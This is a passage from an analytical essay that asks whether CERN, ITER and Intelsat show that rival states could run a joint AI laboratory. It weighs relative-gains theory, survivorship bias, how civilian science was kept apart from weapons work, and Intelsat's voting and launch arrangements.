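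Successful military ventures need the same discount. If someone picked a decisive-technology venture at random and it had succeeded, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5/0.05, or 10, and the reader's estimate should rise from 10 percent to 53 percent. But suppose someone had searched 20 such ventures and reported one that worked. Even if each had only a 5 percent chance of success, there was a 64 percent chance that at least one would succeed. The ratio is then about 1.56, which raises the estimate to only 15 percent. So one impressive example of rivals sharing a weapon shouldn't settle the matter unless the reader also knows how many attempts failed.

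These results depend on how closely success in low-stakes ventures tracks success in decisive ones. An advocate might think that a general willingness to cooperate drives both, so that low-stakes ventures succeed 90 percent of the time in the workable world and only 50 percent in the other. Three ventures picked at random that all succeeded would then raise the probability of the workable hypothesis from 10 percent to 39 percent. Much of the disagreement between advocates and critics is about how strong this link is. Critics think it is weak because of a theory about what states want.

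### Why should military stakes matter?

The theory concerns relative gains, meaning what a state gains from cooperation compared with what its partners or rivals gain. Joseph Grieco set it out in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) as a defence of realism, the school of thought that explains world politics by the lack of any authority above states that could protect them. Because a partner may later become an enemy, a state has to worry about a deal that makes both of them richer but the partner more so. Grieco expressed this as a formula:

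U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is what the deal is worth to the state, V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's gain. The coefficient k, which is always positive, measures how much the state minds a gap between the two gains.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, worked through a case in which a state would gain 25 units and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it accepts. If k is 1, the deal is worth 25 − 35 = −10, so the state rejects it even though it would gain 25 units. The deal breaks even when k equals V/(W − V), here about 0.71.

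Rearranging the formula shows that a state accepts a deal only if its partner's gain, W, is less than V(1 + 1/k), where V is the state's own gain. The partner can gain up to eleven times as much as the state when k is 0.1, but at most 20 percent more when k is 5. Members of a physics laboratory can therefore be relaxed about who learns most from it. Rivals sharing an AI laboratory would each need to be confident that the other wasn't gaining over 20 percent more. It is hard to see how anyone would measure that, since much of the gain would be know-how that researchers take home.

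If the gains are equal, though, the gap is zero and U equals V however large k is. So the formula allows rivals to cooperate on a decisive technology, but only if the gains are split nearly evenly and both sides believe they are, or if a side payment makes up the difference.

Grieco expected k to vary between relationships, according to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his later book. It would be lower between long-standing allies with a common enemy, and higher when a state is in decline or when its partner could easily turn gains into military strength. The notes also describe his main test, which used trade rules agreed in the 1970s. The European Community cooperated where it was content with its share and resisted where it thought the United States would gain more. If Grieco read this correctly, relative gains caused trouble even between allies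 negotiating technical standards and government procurement, and they should cause far more between rivals over AI. But trade negotiators have ordinary commercial reasons to hold out for a larger share, so the test doesn't clearly show that the Community feared for its security.

Lieshout thought that Grieco had neglected what happens if there is no deal. A state may accept an alliance in which its partner gains far more if the alternative is conquest by a third country. The formula can include this by counting an avoided disaster as a gain to both sides. In the example with k at 1, suppose the deal also spares each state a loss of 20 units. The gains become 45 and 80, the gap is still 35, and the deal is worth 10 instead of −10. Governments that feared an uncontrolled AI race badly enough might therefore accept a lopsided joint project. Both would have to see the danger as shared, however,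 because a government that expects to win the race would see little loss to avoid.

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two states. In a simplified example, two rivals that care only about their relative position gain nothing from a deal worth 10 to each, because the gains cancel. If there are three equal rivals, two of them make the same deal, and each state compares its own gain with the average gain of the other two, both partners come out 5 ahead and the third falls 10 behind. A state that refuses to cooperate can therefore lose ground. Frontier AI looks more like the two-state case than most technologies do, because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Snidal's argument still helps explain why a group of middle powers might build something together, as EFAI's members plan to.

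Robert Powell disagreed with Grieco about why states worry about relative gains. His *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) models states that care only about their own gains but can attack one another later. If a stronger state would gain more than it lost by attacking, an unequal deal today puts the weaker state's future at risk, and cooperation breaks down. If fighting would lose a state so much that neither would use the advantage, the same two states can accept the same unequal deal. In Powell's account, k depends on what a lead in the technology would allow a state to do by force, so it isn't a fixed preference.

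Critics can therefore state their claim more precisely. Low military stakes would have helped CERN because no member expected another to turn better knowledge of particles into a successful attack. To apply the claim to AI, the critics have to show more than that armies will find it useful. War between countries that already have nuclear weapons is ruinous for both sides, so a lead in AI would revive the fear of relative gains only if governments thought it could weaken the other side's deterrent or be used to coerce that side in some other way.

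### Easy agreements

Ventures like CERN may also have succeeded because they required little of their members. Some scholars had observed that states comply with most of their treaties most of the time, with hardly any punishment for violations, and had inferred that enforcement is rarely important. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance is high because governments mostly sign agreements that require roughly what they would have done anyway. High compliance with such agreements therefore doesn't show that enforcement would be unimportant for more demanding ones.

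An agreement's *depth* is the difference between what it requires of states and what they would have done without it. States have more to gain from cooperating under a deeper agreement, but usually also more to gain from cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. A good record of compliance with shallow agreements therefore doesn't show that states would comply with deep ones without stronger enforcement.

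CERN is fairly shallow by this measure. Its members pay a subscription that they could otherwise spend on physics at home, but none had to shut down a national programme it considered vital to its safety. ITER's members must contribute more money and wait longer for results, but they don't have to give up a lead either. A monopoly such as MAGIC, which would ban outside development, would be far deeper than either.

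The depth of cooperation and its military stakes often go together, but they can vary separately. A currency union can require governments to give up a great deal without involving military technology. The 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed dealt with the most destructive weapons in existence, but it required little of its members because they had no strong wish to put them there. If CERN succeeded more because it required little of its members than because its military stakes were low, a joint AI venture might work despite AI's military importance, provided it also required little of them. A shared centre for testing models would then have better prospects than a merger of the leading laboratories. But the centre's success would be no better guide than CERN's to whether the merger could work.

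Scholarship on cooperation has a similar bias in the cases it studies. *International Security Institutions* notes that, with a few exceptions, theorists of international institutions have either drawn their examples mostly from economics and the environment or not distinguished those fields from security. Advocates who look to the academic literature for reassurance may therefore find general conclusions that also rest largely on low-stakes cases.

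### Applying the argument to AI

Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), come close to the critics' argument, though they don't call it survivorship bias or discuss proposals for a CERN for AI. They asked how to tell when AGI had entered what they call the runway, the period when it is an engineering problem that a huge effort could solve within a few years. To estimate how much a government might spend on such an effort, they looked at the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak. In 2020 that share was about $80 billion a year.

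Levin and Maas contrasted the atomic bomb project with scientific projects where much less was at stake strategically. By their figures, the Large Hadron Collider cost an average of about $475 million a year to build, and ITER was projected to average just under $2 billion a year. Several countries shared the cost of each project, and the largest technology companies could have paid for either from their research budgets. Levin and Maas concluded that if policymakers understood what AGI could do, they might spend on the scale of the bomb project.

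The contrast is real, but the figures exaggerate it somewhat because they compare the peak years of the American projects with the average years of the international ones. Apollo also counts against the view of critics who think only decisive technologies attract such sums. The Moon landing brought the United States prestige but no means of forcing the Soviet Union to yield. Governments will evidently spend that much for less than military dominance, so heavy spending on AI doesn't prove that a government considers AI decisive.

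Private spending has since overtaken the sums that Levin and Maas thought only a few rich states could manage. When they wrote, no AI laboratory had secured several billion dollars a year. In November 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia reported revenue of $57 billion for a single quarter, about $51 billion of it from data centres. That rate comes to more than $200 billion a year, compared with about $125 billion for 0.4 percent of American GDP at the time. Nvidia's customers are spread around the world and not all of them train frontier models, so its revenue doesn't represent any one project's budget. But one AI developer, OpenAI, had by then announced commitments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing over several years.

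Levin and Maas's argument about timing matters more for this debate. They argued that governments found it easy to support international cooperation on AI in 2020 because they gave up little by doing so. Cooperation brought good publicity, and going it alone offered only modest immediate rewards, such as somewhat better tools for cyberwarfare. AGI might be worth far more, but it seemed distant and uncertain. Levin and Maas expected this calculation to change abruptly once governments believed that enough money could produce AGI within a few years. Each government would reason that its rival could also sprint for AGI, and might start early to avoid coming second, even if neither wanted to use AGI to dominate anyone.

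If that is right, an advocate can't avoid the problem of extrapolation by citing cooperation on AI itself. Agreements made when AGI seemed remote are low-stakes cases, like CERN, even though they nominally concern the same technology. A joint laboratory founded while the stakes seemed low would also have to survive its members deciding that the stakes were high, which neither CERN nor ITER has yet had to do.

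They imagined governments discovering the runway and launching projects on it, perhaps in secret. Instead, companies have raised the money over several years, largely in public. They listed a sudden jump in a laboratory's funding as one of the warning signs, so by that measure the runway may already be in sight. But a gradual, visible build-up gives governments more time to adjust their policies, and less reason to panic, than a secret breakthrough would.

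*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper written with AI assistance, offers a more recent and much more pessimistic comparison. It compares AI governance with successful arms control on eight dimensions, including strategic value, how far civilian uses can be separated from military ones, how easily states can verify compliance, and how hard it is for newcomers to enter. Dasdan finds AI less favourable on every dimension and concludes that coordinating on it is structurally harder than coordinating on nuclear weapons was.

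Some of this is persuasive, particularly the point that the same AI systems serve economic and military purposes, which gives a government two reasons to refuse limits. The claim that AI has low barriers to entry fits badly with the cost of frontier development, although it is truer of the smaller models that others build later. Dasdan also cites the war in Ukraine as confirmation, because both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. But those countries were already fighting each other, so they are a poor guide to what rivals at peace would agree to.

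The comparison has the same weakness that critics find in the case for CERN, because its benchmark includes only successful arms control. It can show that AI differs from the weapons that states managed to restrict, but not which of the eight differences matters. To find that out, Dasdan would also need to check whether the weapons in failed attempts resembled AI in strategic value or in something else. A joint venture also differs from arms control in that its members gain a share in a capability instead of giving one up. This gives states a reason to join that a ban lacks, but it also means that each member helps to strengthen its rivals.

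## Were CERN and ITER possible because their science was not a weapon?

The historian John Krige writes in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004) that in the late 1940s high-energy physics hadn't yet become separate from nuclear research, and that talk of physics brought to mind reactors, bombs and state secrets. Critics who say that CERN succeeded because particle physics doesn't win wars are describing the subject as people know it today, not as governments saw it then. CERN's founders had to find a part of nuclear science that governments would agree to share. Fusion researchers later faced a similar problem, long before anyone proposed ITER.

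### How CERN's founders left reactors out

Several of the physicists behind CERN got to know each other as advisers to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which debated the Baruch Plan. One of them, Lew Kowarski, recalls in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that they learned there how to work with diplomats and soon saw that they could use this skill to get a laboratory. The failed attempt to control the dangerous part of atomic energy thus produced some of the contacts that helped countries cooperate on a safer part.

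The idea for CERN became public in December 1949 at a European cultural conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, who ran the French atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie proposing a European laboratory with more money than any one country could provide. De Broglie didn't mention nuclear physics, though Dautry did in his own speech. De Broglie wrote that joint effort was easier in intellectual work than elsewhere because material and national interests played a smaller part in it, a point today's critics of the CERN comparison would accept. He also wrote that this joint effort would set an example for other fields, and the comparison's advocates rely on that claim.

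Nuclear physics was the natural choice, but Kowarski says that governments, though ready to fund anything atomic, also tended to keep such work secret and do it alone. The physicists therefore chose a field that avoided uranium fission but was close enough to it for discoveries to help the members' national programmes. By June 1950 the obvious candidate was high-energy physics, which studies the particles that appear when fast beams strike atomic nuclei. The national programmes included Britain's work on a bomb, so nobody in 1950 could have promised that the laboratory would have no military use. Kowarski was writing in 1961, when the choice had already proved successful, and he may have made the reasoning tidier than it was.

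The French wanted a reactor as well. Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, helped rule it out. In June 1950, as a US delegate to UNESCO's conference in Florence, he put forward a resolution authorising UNESCO to encourage regional laboratories. The resolution named no field, but The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported the next day that he had proposed a nuclear physics laboratory with a cyclotron, an early type of accelerator. Many Europeans thought he meant a reactor too, because his model was Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York State that was about to have both. According to Krige, Rabi wanted to copy only the way Brookhaven was organised, with governments in place of the nine universities behind it. He thought a shared reactor would break up the project, since each government would put its own atomic programme and its private dealings with Washington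 first.

Krige added in *CERN's Early History Revisited* (2005), a reply to readers' letters, that a reactor would also have kept West Germany out. An Allied law of 1946 banned Germans from building reactors and from doing applied nuclear physics. As late as August 1948, the American military government refused to let scientists in Göttingen have even a modest accelerator.

*Cool heads in the cold war* (Petitjean, 2006) reports that a group of physicists meeting in Geneva in December 1950 chose an accelerator over a reactor. Twelve states later signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in September 1954. Under its second article, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The third article, as amended in 1971, requires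 members to help exchange scientific information, but a member may withhold anything it thinks would harm its security if disclosed.

If every result is public, as the publication rule requires, no member can get far ahead of another by knowing more, so the gap between the partners' gains in Grieco's relative-gains formula stays small. The rule also makes it harder to run a secret weapons programme inside the laboratory. Members could still gain unequally from contracts and trained staff, but those gains were unlikely to make anyone fear an attack.

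### What the United States wanted from CERN

Krige argues more broadly that CERN served American foreign policy. Washington wanted to bring West Germany back into Western Europe as a barrier to communism, without letting it become a military threat again. A month before Rabi's speech, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman had proposed pursuing this aim by putting coal and steel production under a shared authority. Rabi's laboratory would similarly let German scientists do first-rate physics again, but inside an international body that kept them away from weapons.

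CERN also offered the United States military benefits. President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb earlier in 1950, and the physicist Edward Teller, who championed it, wanted at least a quarter of American physicists in war work. If Europeans did basic research in the open, Americans could use the results while their own physicists went back to weapons. Alan Waterman, director of the US National Science Foundation, said in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft all rested on discoveries from abroad. CERN would also be a good place to find out how capable foreign scientists were. A panel that included Rabi gave this as one reason to value scientific exchange in a State Department report of May 1950.

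In *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, objected that Rabi's proposal mostly summed up what European physicists and politicians had already worked out. Krige replied that he was explaining American motives, not assigning credit. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Europeans had the plan and Rabi reassured them that Washington wouldn't block it. Schopper also quotes a 1984 speech in which Rabi said that the bomb had played a large part in making CERN possible.

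A good deal was at stake strategically in CERN, and most of it favoured cooperation, so a lack of strategic stakes does not explain its success. But the critics are right about the narrower claim that no member expected another to get a weapon out of CERN.

Even that was only an expectation. Officials had just watched the discovery of nuclear fission lead to a bomb in under seven years, yet twelve governments still paid for research in a neighbouring field. This suggests that states will share a science without being sure that armies can't use it. They seem to have needed only to see no new military use coming and to have control over the parts that already had one. Frontier AI does not meet even these weaker conditions, because armed forces already use it.

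CERN also brought together only one side of the Cold War, along with a few neutral countries. Kowarski writes that UNESCO invited all its European members to the founding conference in December 1951 and that Eastern Europe didn't respond. Petitjean writes that the planners had explicitly excluded the Eastern countries a year earlier. Both may be right, if the invitation was a formality. The Soviet bloc went on to found its own laboratory at Dubna. Physics without reactors was safe enough for France and West Germany to share, but it didn't bring the two blocs into one organisation, which is a serious problem for anyone who cites CERN in support of a joint US-Chinese laboratory.

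Britain also hesitated, because it thought it was ahead of the rest of Europe in particle physics. It stayed out of the provisional agreement of 1952, and Petitjean quotes a British physicist who called the project one of UNESCO's "high-flown and crazy ideas". A leader can evidently be reluctant to share even in a field without weapons, although Britain overcame its reluctance fairly quickly and signed the Convention.

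Factors other than low military stakes could also explain CERN's success. Kowarski credited an ambitious and clearly defined machine, scientists' involvement in the planning from the start, and a cheap first stage. The planners expected the provisional organisation to need only $200,000 to $250,000, and enough governments ratified it in under three months because it required so little. The first agreement was very shallow, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, and the members deepened it once they had begun to work together. Kowarski, like Hoos and Irgens, was drawing on a single success, but a cheap first stage could help an AI project whatever the military stakes were.

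### Why fusion was secret, and what governments released in 1958

Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fusion, so the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept fusion research secret in the early 1950s. Research on civilian fusion power ran alongside the weapons programmes and was also classified, as Barbara Hof explains in *Fusion divided* (2025). A power reactor would also have had some military value, because fusion releases neutrons, which can turn uranium into plutonium for bombs.

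All three governments changed course for a UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in September 1958. Hoping to develop civilian uses, they let scientists publish their work on controlled fusion, and each government presented its progress. The scientists found that they had duplicated much of one another's work, using strikingly similar methods, and that nobody was near a working reactor. The head of Britain's main atomic laboratory had already retracted an optimistic claim about its fusion machine, ZETA. Governments may therefore have suspected that they had little to lose from openness, but the full extent of the disappointment became clear only afterwards.

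They released only one kind of fusion research. Magnetic confinement, which ITER uses, holds a thin, hot gas of charged particles, called a plasma, in a magnetic field. Inertial confinement crushes a small pellet of fuel with lasers or particle beams, so that it burns before it has time to fly apart. For a mixture of deuterium and tritium at a suitable temperature, either method has to meet roughly the same condition:

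density × confinement time ≥ about 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre

Confinement time here means how long the fuel keeps its heat. The fuel in a magnetic machine has about 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, so it must keep its heat for a few seconds. A crushed pellet may have 10³¹ particles per cubic metre, so tens of trillionths of a second are enough.

A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fuel and burns it in an instant, but it uses a fission bomb instead of lasers. Weapons designers can therefore learn much more from experiments on pellets than from experiments on a machine like ITER. Hof writes that governments kept inertial confinement classified because of this connection. But scientists developed the method only after 1960, so the officials who opened the field in 1958 can't have fully settled where the line between open and classified research would run. Their successors had to apply it to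 the new technique.

### Europe's first attempt at a joint fusion project

Declassification didn't lead straight to cooperation. In 1958 CERN's managers, who worried about losing engineers once the big accelerator was finished, proposed that CERN study fusion jointly with Euratom, the new atomic agency of six Western European countries. One option was a European fusion laboratory. The CERN members outside Euratom blocked the plan, and Britain opposed it most strongly. CERN's council then agreed to a study group that could only review the field and make non-binding recommendations, with Euratom as an observer.

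Britain led Western Europe in fusion and didn't want to give its expertise away. It was also restoring its nuclear partnership with the United States, and the two countries signed a defence agreement less than a week after the council's decision. Hof found a confidential note in which a British adviser admitted that others might see the delegation's conduct as "sabotage" of what the French and Italians wanted. In 1959 the study group declined to recommend a joint laboratory, and Britain built its own at Culham, near Oxford. The group seems to have broken up in 1964 after ten meetings.

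Advocates who cite CERN don't mention this failure, though it is a useful comparison with CERN's success. The countries were mostly allies or neutrals and already shared a laboratory, whose own managers proposed the project. But fusion had only just emerged from the weapons programmes and might one day be worth a lot of money. CERN's leaders gave much the same reason in 1959, when they advised against entering a field with commercial and strategic significance.

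Military stakes weren't the only difference, though. Some physicists feared that fusion would take money from accelerators, several governments disliked Euratom, and the science was too immature to justify one big machine. Later events suggest that these obstacles mattered a great deal. In the 1970s Britain and its European partners agreed to build the Joint European Torus, a magnetic fusion machine that started up at Culham in 1983. The military importance of magnetic fusion had probably changed little since 1958, but the experiments had become too large for one country to pay for comfortably, and Britain had joined the European Community and, with it, Euratom.

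### ITER and the Cold War

Magnetic fusion was one of the easier subjects for the two blocs to discuss. In 1969 British scientists took a laser to Moscow and confirmed Soviet claims about the tokamak, the doughnut-shaped design that ITER uses. Yet when the 1985 Geneva summit set ITER in motion, officials in Washington still disagreed about whether to go ahead. The Energy Department, which ran American fusion research, wanted to share the cost of the next machine. Defense Department officials objected that Soviet engineers might pick up technology with military uses. They worried less about fusion itself than about the advanced equipment a fusion machine needs.

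The compromise was to begin with a design. From 1988 to 1990, teams from the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan worked out a conceptual design at Garching, near Munich, under the IAEA, without having to build anything together or exchange sensitive hardware. Detailed engineering began only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and the members didn't sign the agreement to build ITER until November 2006. ITER is therefore good evidence that Cold War rivals could plan an expensive machine together, even when some officials doubted that the project was harmless, but much weaker evidence that they would have built one.

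Article 20 of the 2006 ITER agreement allows members to use the material, equipment and technology they produce or receive under the agreement only for peaceful purposes. They may not transfer any of it to others for making nuclear weapons or for any other non-peaceful purpose. But the article doesn't restrict what they do with anything they develop independently. This suits a membership that includes the United States, Russia, China, India and, through the EU, France, all of which have nuclear weapons.

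CERN's founders kept the most sensitive equipment out of the laboratory. ITER can't fully do the same because it will need tritium, which weapons makers also use to make warheads more powerful. It therefore depends more on its members' promises about use.

### Could AI have a separate civilian part?

Advocates can reply that the military stakes in particle physics and fusion were low partly because people had worked to lower them. CERN's founders turned down a reactor that France wanted, and governments divided fusion research into a part they would publish and a part they wouldn't. The critics treat low stakes as a fact about these fields that happened to make cooperation easy. But military stakes don't simply confound the comparison between successes and failures, because lowering them was one of the ways the successful ventures succeeded. People designing a joint AI project could try to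 lower the stakes too.

CERN's founders could leave out the dangerous work because it needed different equipment, a reactor, and the accelerator research that remained was still well worth doing. Any visiting physicist can tell an accelerator from a reactor, and nobody can quietly convert one into the other. With frontier AI, the same chips can train a model for medicine or for war, and often one model will serve for both. A system that is good at finding software flaws can help a hospital fix them or an army exploit them. Members of an AI project could promise peaceful use, as ITER's do, but a model is much easier to copy than a reactor part, and a government could adapt its copy at home without anyone noticing.

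CERN's publication rule would also cause trouble at a joint AI laboratory. At CERN, openness reassured people without giving anyone a weapon. If an AI laboratory published its best models, it would give them to every government and criminal group outside it. If it kept them secret, outsiders would have reason to suspect a weapons programme, and members would have to trust each other with the secrets.

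Some AI work might still pass CERN's test. A laboratory could build narrow models for weather forecasting or concentrate on the kind of safety research that Ho and colleagues propose. Someone would have to keep checking that the work still passed, because a technology's military relevance can change. By the 1970s, according to Hof, some CERN staff were exploring whether accelerator beams could drive inertial fusion, while governments still kept part of that subject secret.

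Law professor Kevin Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), doubts that governments would agree on such a line. He considers CERN as a model for international research into AI's risks and concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice. CERN began with a small group of neighbouring countries that had similar values, at a time of unusual enthusiasm for international bodies. These countries could agree on a clear purpose because there was hardly any path from particle collisions to a weapon. Governments disagree about what AI research should be for, and many want AI for their armed forces and economies.

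Frazier also points out that several of CERN's members closed national physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to Geneva. He thinks governments are unlikely to pool AI resources in this way. The United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China, and American law bars even citizens of Japan, an ally, from sensitive research that the US government sponsors. He therefore prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses other people's research and requires much less sharing.

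CERN also began in a hostile period. The Korean War broke out in the same month as Rabi's speech, and according to Krige, the Cold War gave Washington a reason to support the laboratory. Frazier's contrast between the cooperative mood of CERN's early years and today's hostility therefore relies on hindsight. CERN started without the Soviet bloc, and a group of allies could do the same with AI. The objection about purpose is harder to answer. Frazier allows that governments might share more with a body devoted to risk research if they were confident that it wouldn't directly serve another member's military or commercial aims. Such a body would apply CERN's approach to a much smaller part of the field.

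A separated laboratory would also leave the dangerous work in national hands. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and CERN had no say in either programme. Seifert suggests that American support for a European laboratory without reactors may have delayed the French bomb by two to ten years, but doesn't explain the figure, and France had its own atomic energy commission throughout. This matters little if the aim is to share the cost of research, but a great deal if the aim is to end the race to build the most capable AI systems, as MAGIC's designers hope to do, because the race would continue outside the laboratory. They want governments to share the kind of work that CERN's founders deliberately left out. Governments tried to do that for atomic energy with the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted.

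## Does Intelsat answer the criticism?

Intelsat gives advocates a stronger reply to the critics than CERN or ITER does, because the United States valued satellites for strategic reasons and was far enough ahead to build a global system alone. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill make this case in a March 2025 report for Forethought, calling Intelsat a "proof of concept" for jointly building a technology that matters both commercially and strategically. They argue that the United States worked with other countries because of satellites' strategic importance. If that is right, high strategic stakes can sometimes help cooperation.

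### How the United States shared its lead

In 1962 Congress provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that would set up a global system together with other countries. Communications carriers held half its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. When Intelsat began in August 1964, COMSAT managed the whole system and cast the American votes. It hired other companies to build the satellites, choosing them on quality, price and delivery. If bids were about equal, it had to try to spread the work among the members in proportion to their shares.

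Each member's votes depended on how much it would use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Hadshar and MacAskill put the American share at 60.1 percent, but this is presumably a slip, because the treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61. Countries that joined later could hold up to 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. A share of 61 percent could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 percent, which is close to the floor of 50.5 percent that Hadshar and MacAskill report. A share of 60.1 percent could have fallen to 49.9, leaving the United States without a majority.

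With its majority, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone, as long as members with another 8.5 percent of the vote attended the meeting. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, it needed a further 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 percent between them, so the United States also needed at least one European member. But if the members failed to agree within sixty days on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches for the first global system, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent, and the United States could go ahead with those three countries even if every European member objected. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

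The arrangement worked quickly. Intelsat achieved basic global coverage in 1969, though the negotiators had aimed for it by late 1967.

The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate them. A paper for talks in Rome in February 1964 appears in *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a State Department volume of declassified documents. In it, American officials wrote that their bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the early years, while the country had a monopoly on rockets and the communications technology. They expected the Europeans to let COMSAT run the temporary system only in return for assurances about the permanent one. COMSAT wanted to deal with countries one at a time, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating as a group, which gave them more bargaining power than their technology did.

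The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board, however much it used the system. The board could make an important decision with two-thirds of the votes, or with the support of all but three of its governors, however many votes those three held. An American governor with 40 percent could block a two-thirds majority but could not stop nearly all the others from acting together. COMSAT stayed on as manager only until 1979. The United States, the leading country, therefore gave up its veto less than nine years after founding the venture, something neither CERN nor ITER ever required of anyone. But it had expected its technical lead to shrink by then, so it was giving up influence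 it thought it would lose anyway.

The United States shared voluntarily. According to Hadshar and MacAskill, it committed itself to an international system before consulting other governments, and the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival but realised they couldn't build one. In a study of American strategy and communications satellites from 1958 to 1972, Grosselin likewise finds that three administrations put collaboration, especially with newly independent countries, ahead of short-term profit. In the White House's *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966), the president told federal agencies to encourage poorer countries to build ground stations.

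However, satellites gave the United States a reason to cooperate that AI may not. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so a global system could not work unless other countries built stations or let someone else build them. The United States also needed foreign votes to reserve radio frequencies for space, because each country had one vote in the body that allocated them. A government with an advanced AI system could use it at home without foreign partners.

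The United States also shared its lead only with countries it didn't fear. It had invited the Soviet Union to talks several times, but when Moscow accepted in February 1964, the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended waiting until June. He wrote that by then talks with the Europeans and others should have gone far enough to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal", according to the State Department volume. The Soviet Union was not a founding member and later set up a much smaller system, Intersputnik. Like CERN, Intelsat began with one side of the Cold War and a few neutral countries.

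### Why the military satellites stayed separate

Hadshar and MacAskill write that the Pentagon influenced Intelsat's choice of geosynchronous satellites, which stay above roughly the same place on earth. These satellites work with simple ground stations that troops might carry, and the Pentagon hoped to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages.

The documents from 1964 make that influence look weaker. According to NASA, the government cancelled Advent, the military's own geosynchronous satellite project, in 1962 because the spacecraft was too complex, the rocket was late and the project was over budget. By April 1963 the Defense Department was planning a network of medium-altitude satellites instead. In May 1964 Chet Holifield, who chaired a House subcommittee on military operations, warned President Johnson that geosynchronous satellites would not meet the military's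 specifications. The Pentagon may well have liked these satellites in principle, but Intelsat doesn't seem to have chosen them to suit the military's plans.

For several months the Pentagon and COMSAT also tried to combine their systems. In March 1964 the deputy defence secretary, Cyrus Vance, asked Johnson for authority to sign an agreement under which COMSAT would carry traffic for the government's own network, which had to keep working in any emergency, including a nuclear attack. American officials took the plan to London, Paris, Bonn and Rome, and a British diplomat then told them the European governments considered it a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria reportedly said they couldn't join a system that set aside half its capacity for the American military. Chayes still thought an agreement was possible if it gave the Pentagon only options (*Memorandum From the Legal Adviser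 (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*). The House Committee on Government Operations spent the second part of its hearings, *Satellite communications, 1964* (1964), on how the deal with the Europeans would affect the Pentagon's use of COMSAT.

The Pentagon eventually got its own satellites, and Sweden and Austria joined the civilian system. This episode supports the critics better than anything else in Intelsat's history, since partners who were happy to share telephone satellites balked when the military was going to use the same satellites. But the mechanism isn't quite the one the critics describe. Chayes reported that the Europeans didn't react strongly, and they seem to have worried more about neutrality and public opinion than about an American attack. Military use can evidently put partners off even when none of them feels threatened. Holifield also pointed out that the military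 equipment would add weight and complexity, so COMSAT might have found the plan unprofitable even without the partners' objections.

The treaties separated civilian and military uses only loosely. The 1964 agreements had no clause on military use. The 1971 agreement allowed Intelsat to offer specialised services, such as navigation and weather observation, only "other than for military purposes". That restriction didn't cover ordinary telephone lines and leased circuits, so the wording didn't prevent an army from renting a line. Governments could also build separate satellites purely for national security without consulting Intelsat. CERN's founders, by contrast, had banned military work from the laboratory.

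### Did the members share the rockets?

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with some changes, carry a warhead to another continent. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that this made control of such rockets militarily significant. Rockets were therefore the closest thing to a strategically decisive technology in Intelsat's system, which makes them a better test of the criticism than the satellites.

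Intelsat's members didn't share launch technology. Hadshar and MacAskill list free access to all inventions, technical data and information among the benefits of membership, but the Special Agreement that accompanied the 1964 treaty was narrower. In the UK Foreign Office text, Article 10 let members use contractors' inventions without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system, and excluded everything about "launchers and launchings". Article 6 kept the cost of developing launchers out of the shared budget, apart from the cost of adapting them. Members could buy launches together without paying to develop a rocket or learning how to build one.

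The United States also limited what it would give to foreign satellite programmes outside Intelsat. Johnson approved a policy on this in September 1965, and his national security adviser sent it to the departments in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965). Under the version Rostow (1967) circulated in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, officials could refuse to supply satellites, rockets, detailed drawings, manufacturing methods or launches to a country that meant to use them for a commercial system that conflicted with Intelsat. They could also refuse to supply them for military satellites that didn't fit in with the American defence system. They decided case by case through export licences and didn't have to take the applicant's word about what the equipment was for.

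Forethought's timeline describes this memorandum as a ban on launching communications satellites from the United States for anyone but Intelsat. But the 1967 text allowed officials to refuse such launches without requiring them to. In 1974 France and Germany launched their own communications satellite on an American rocket.

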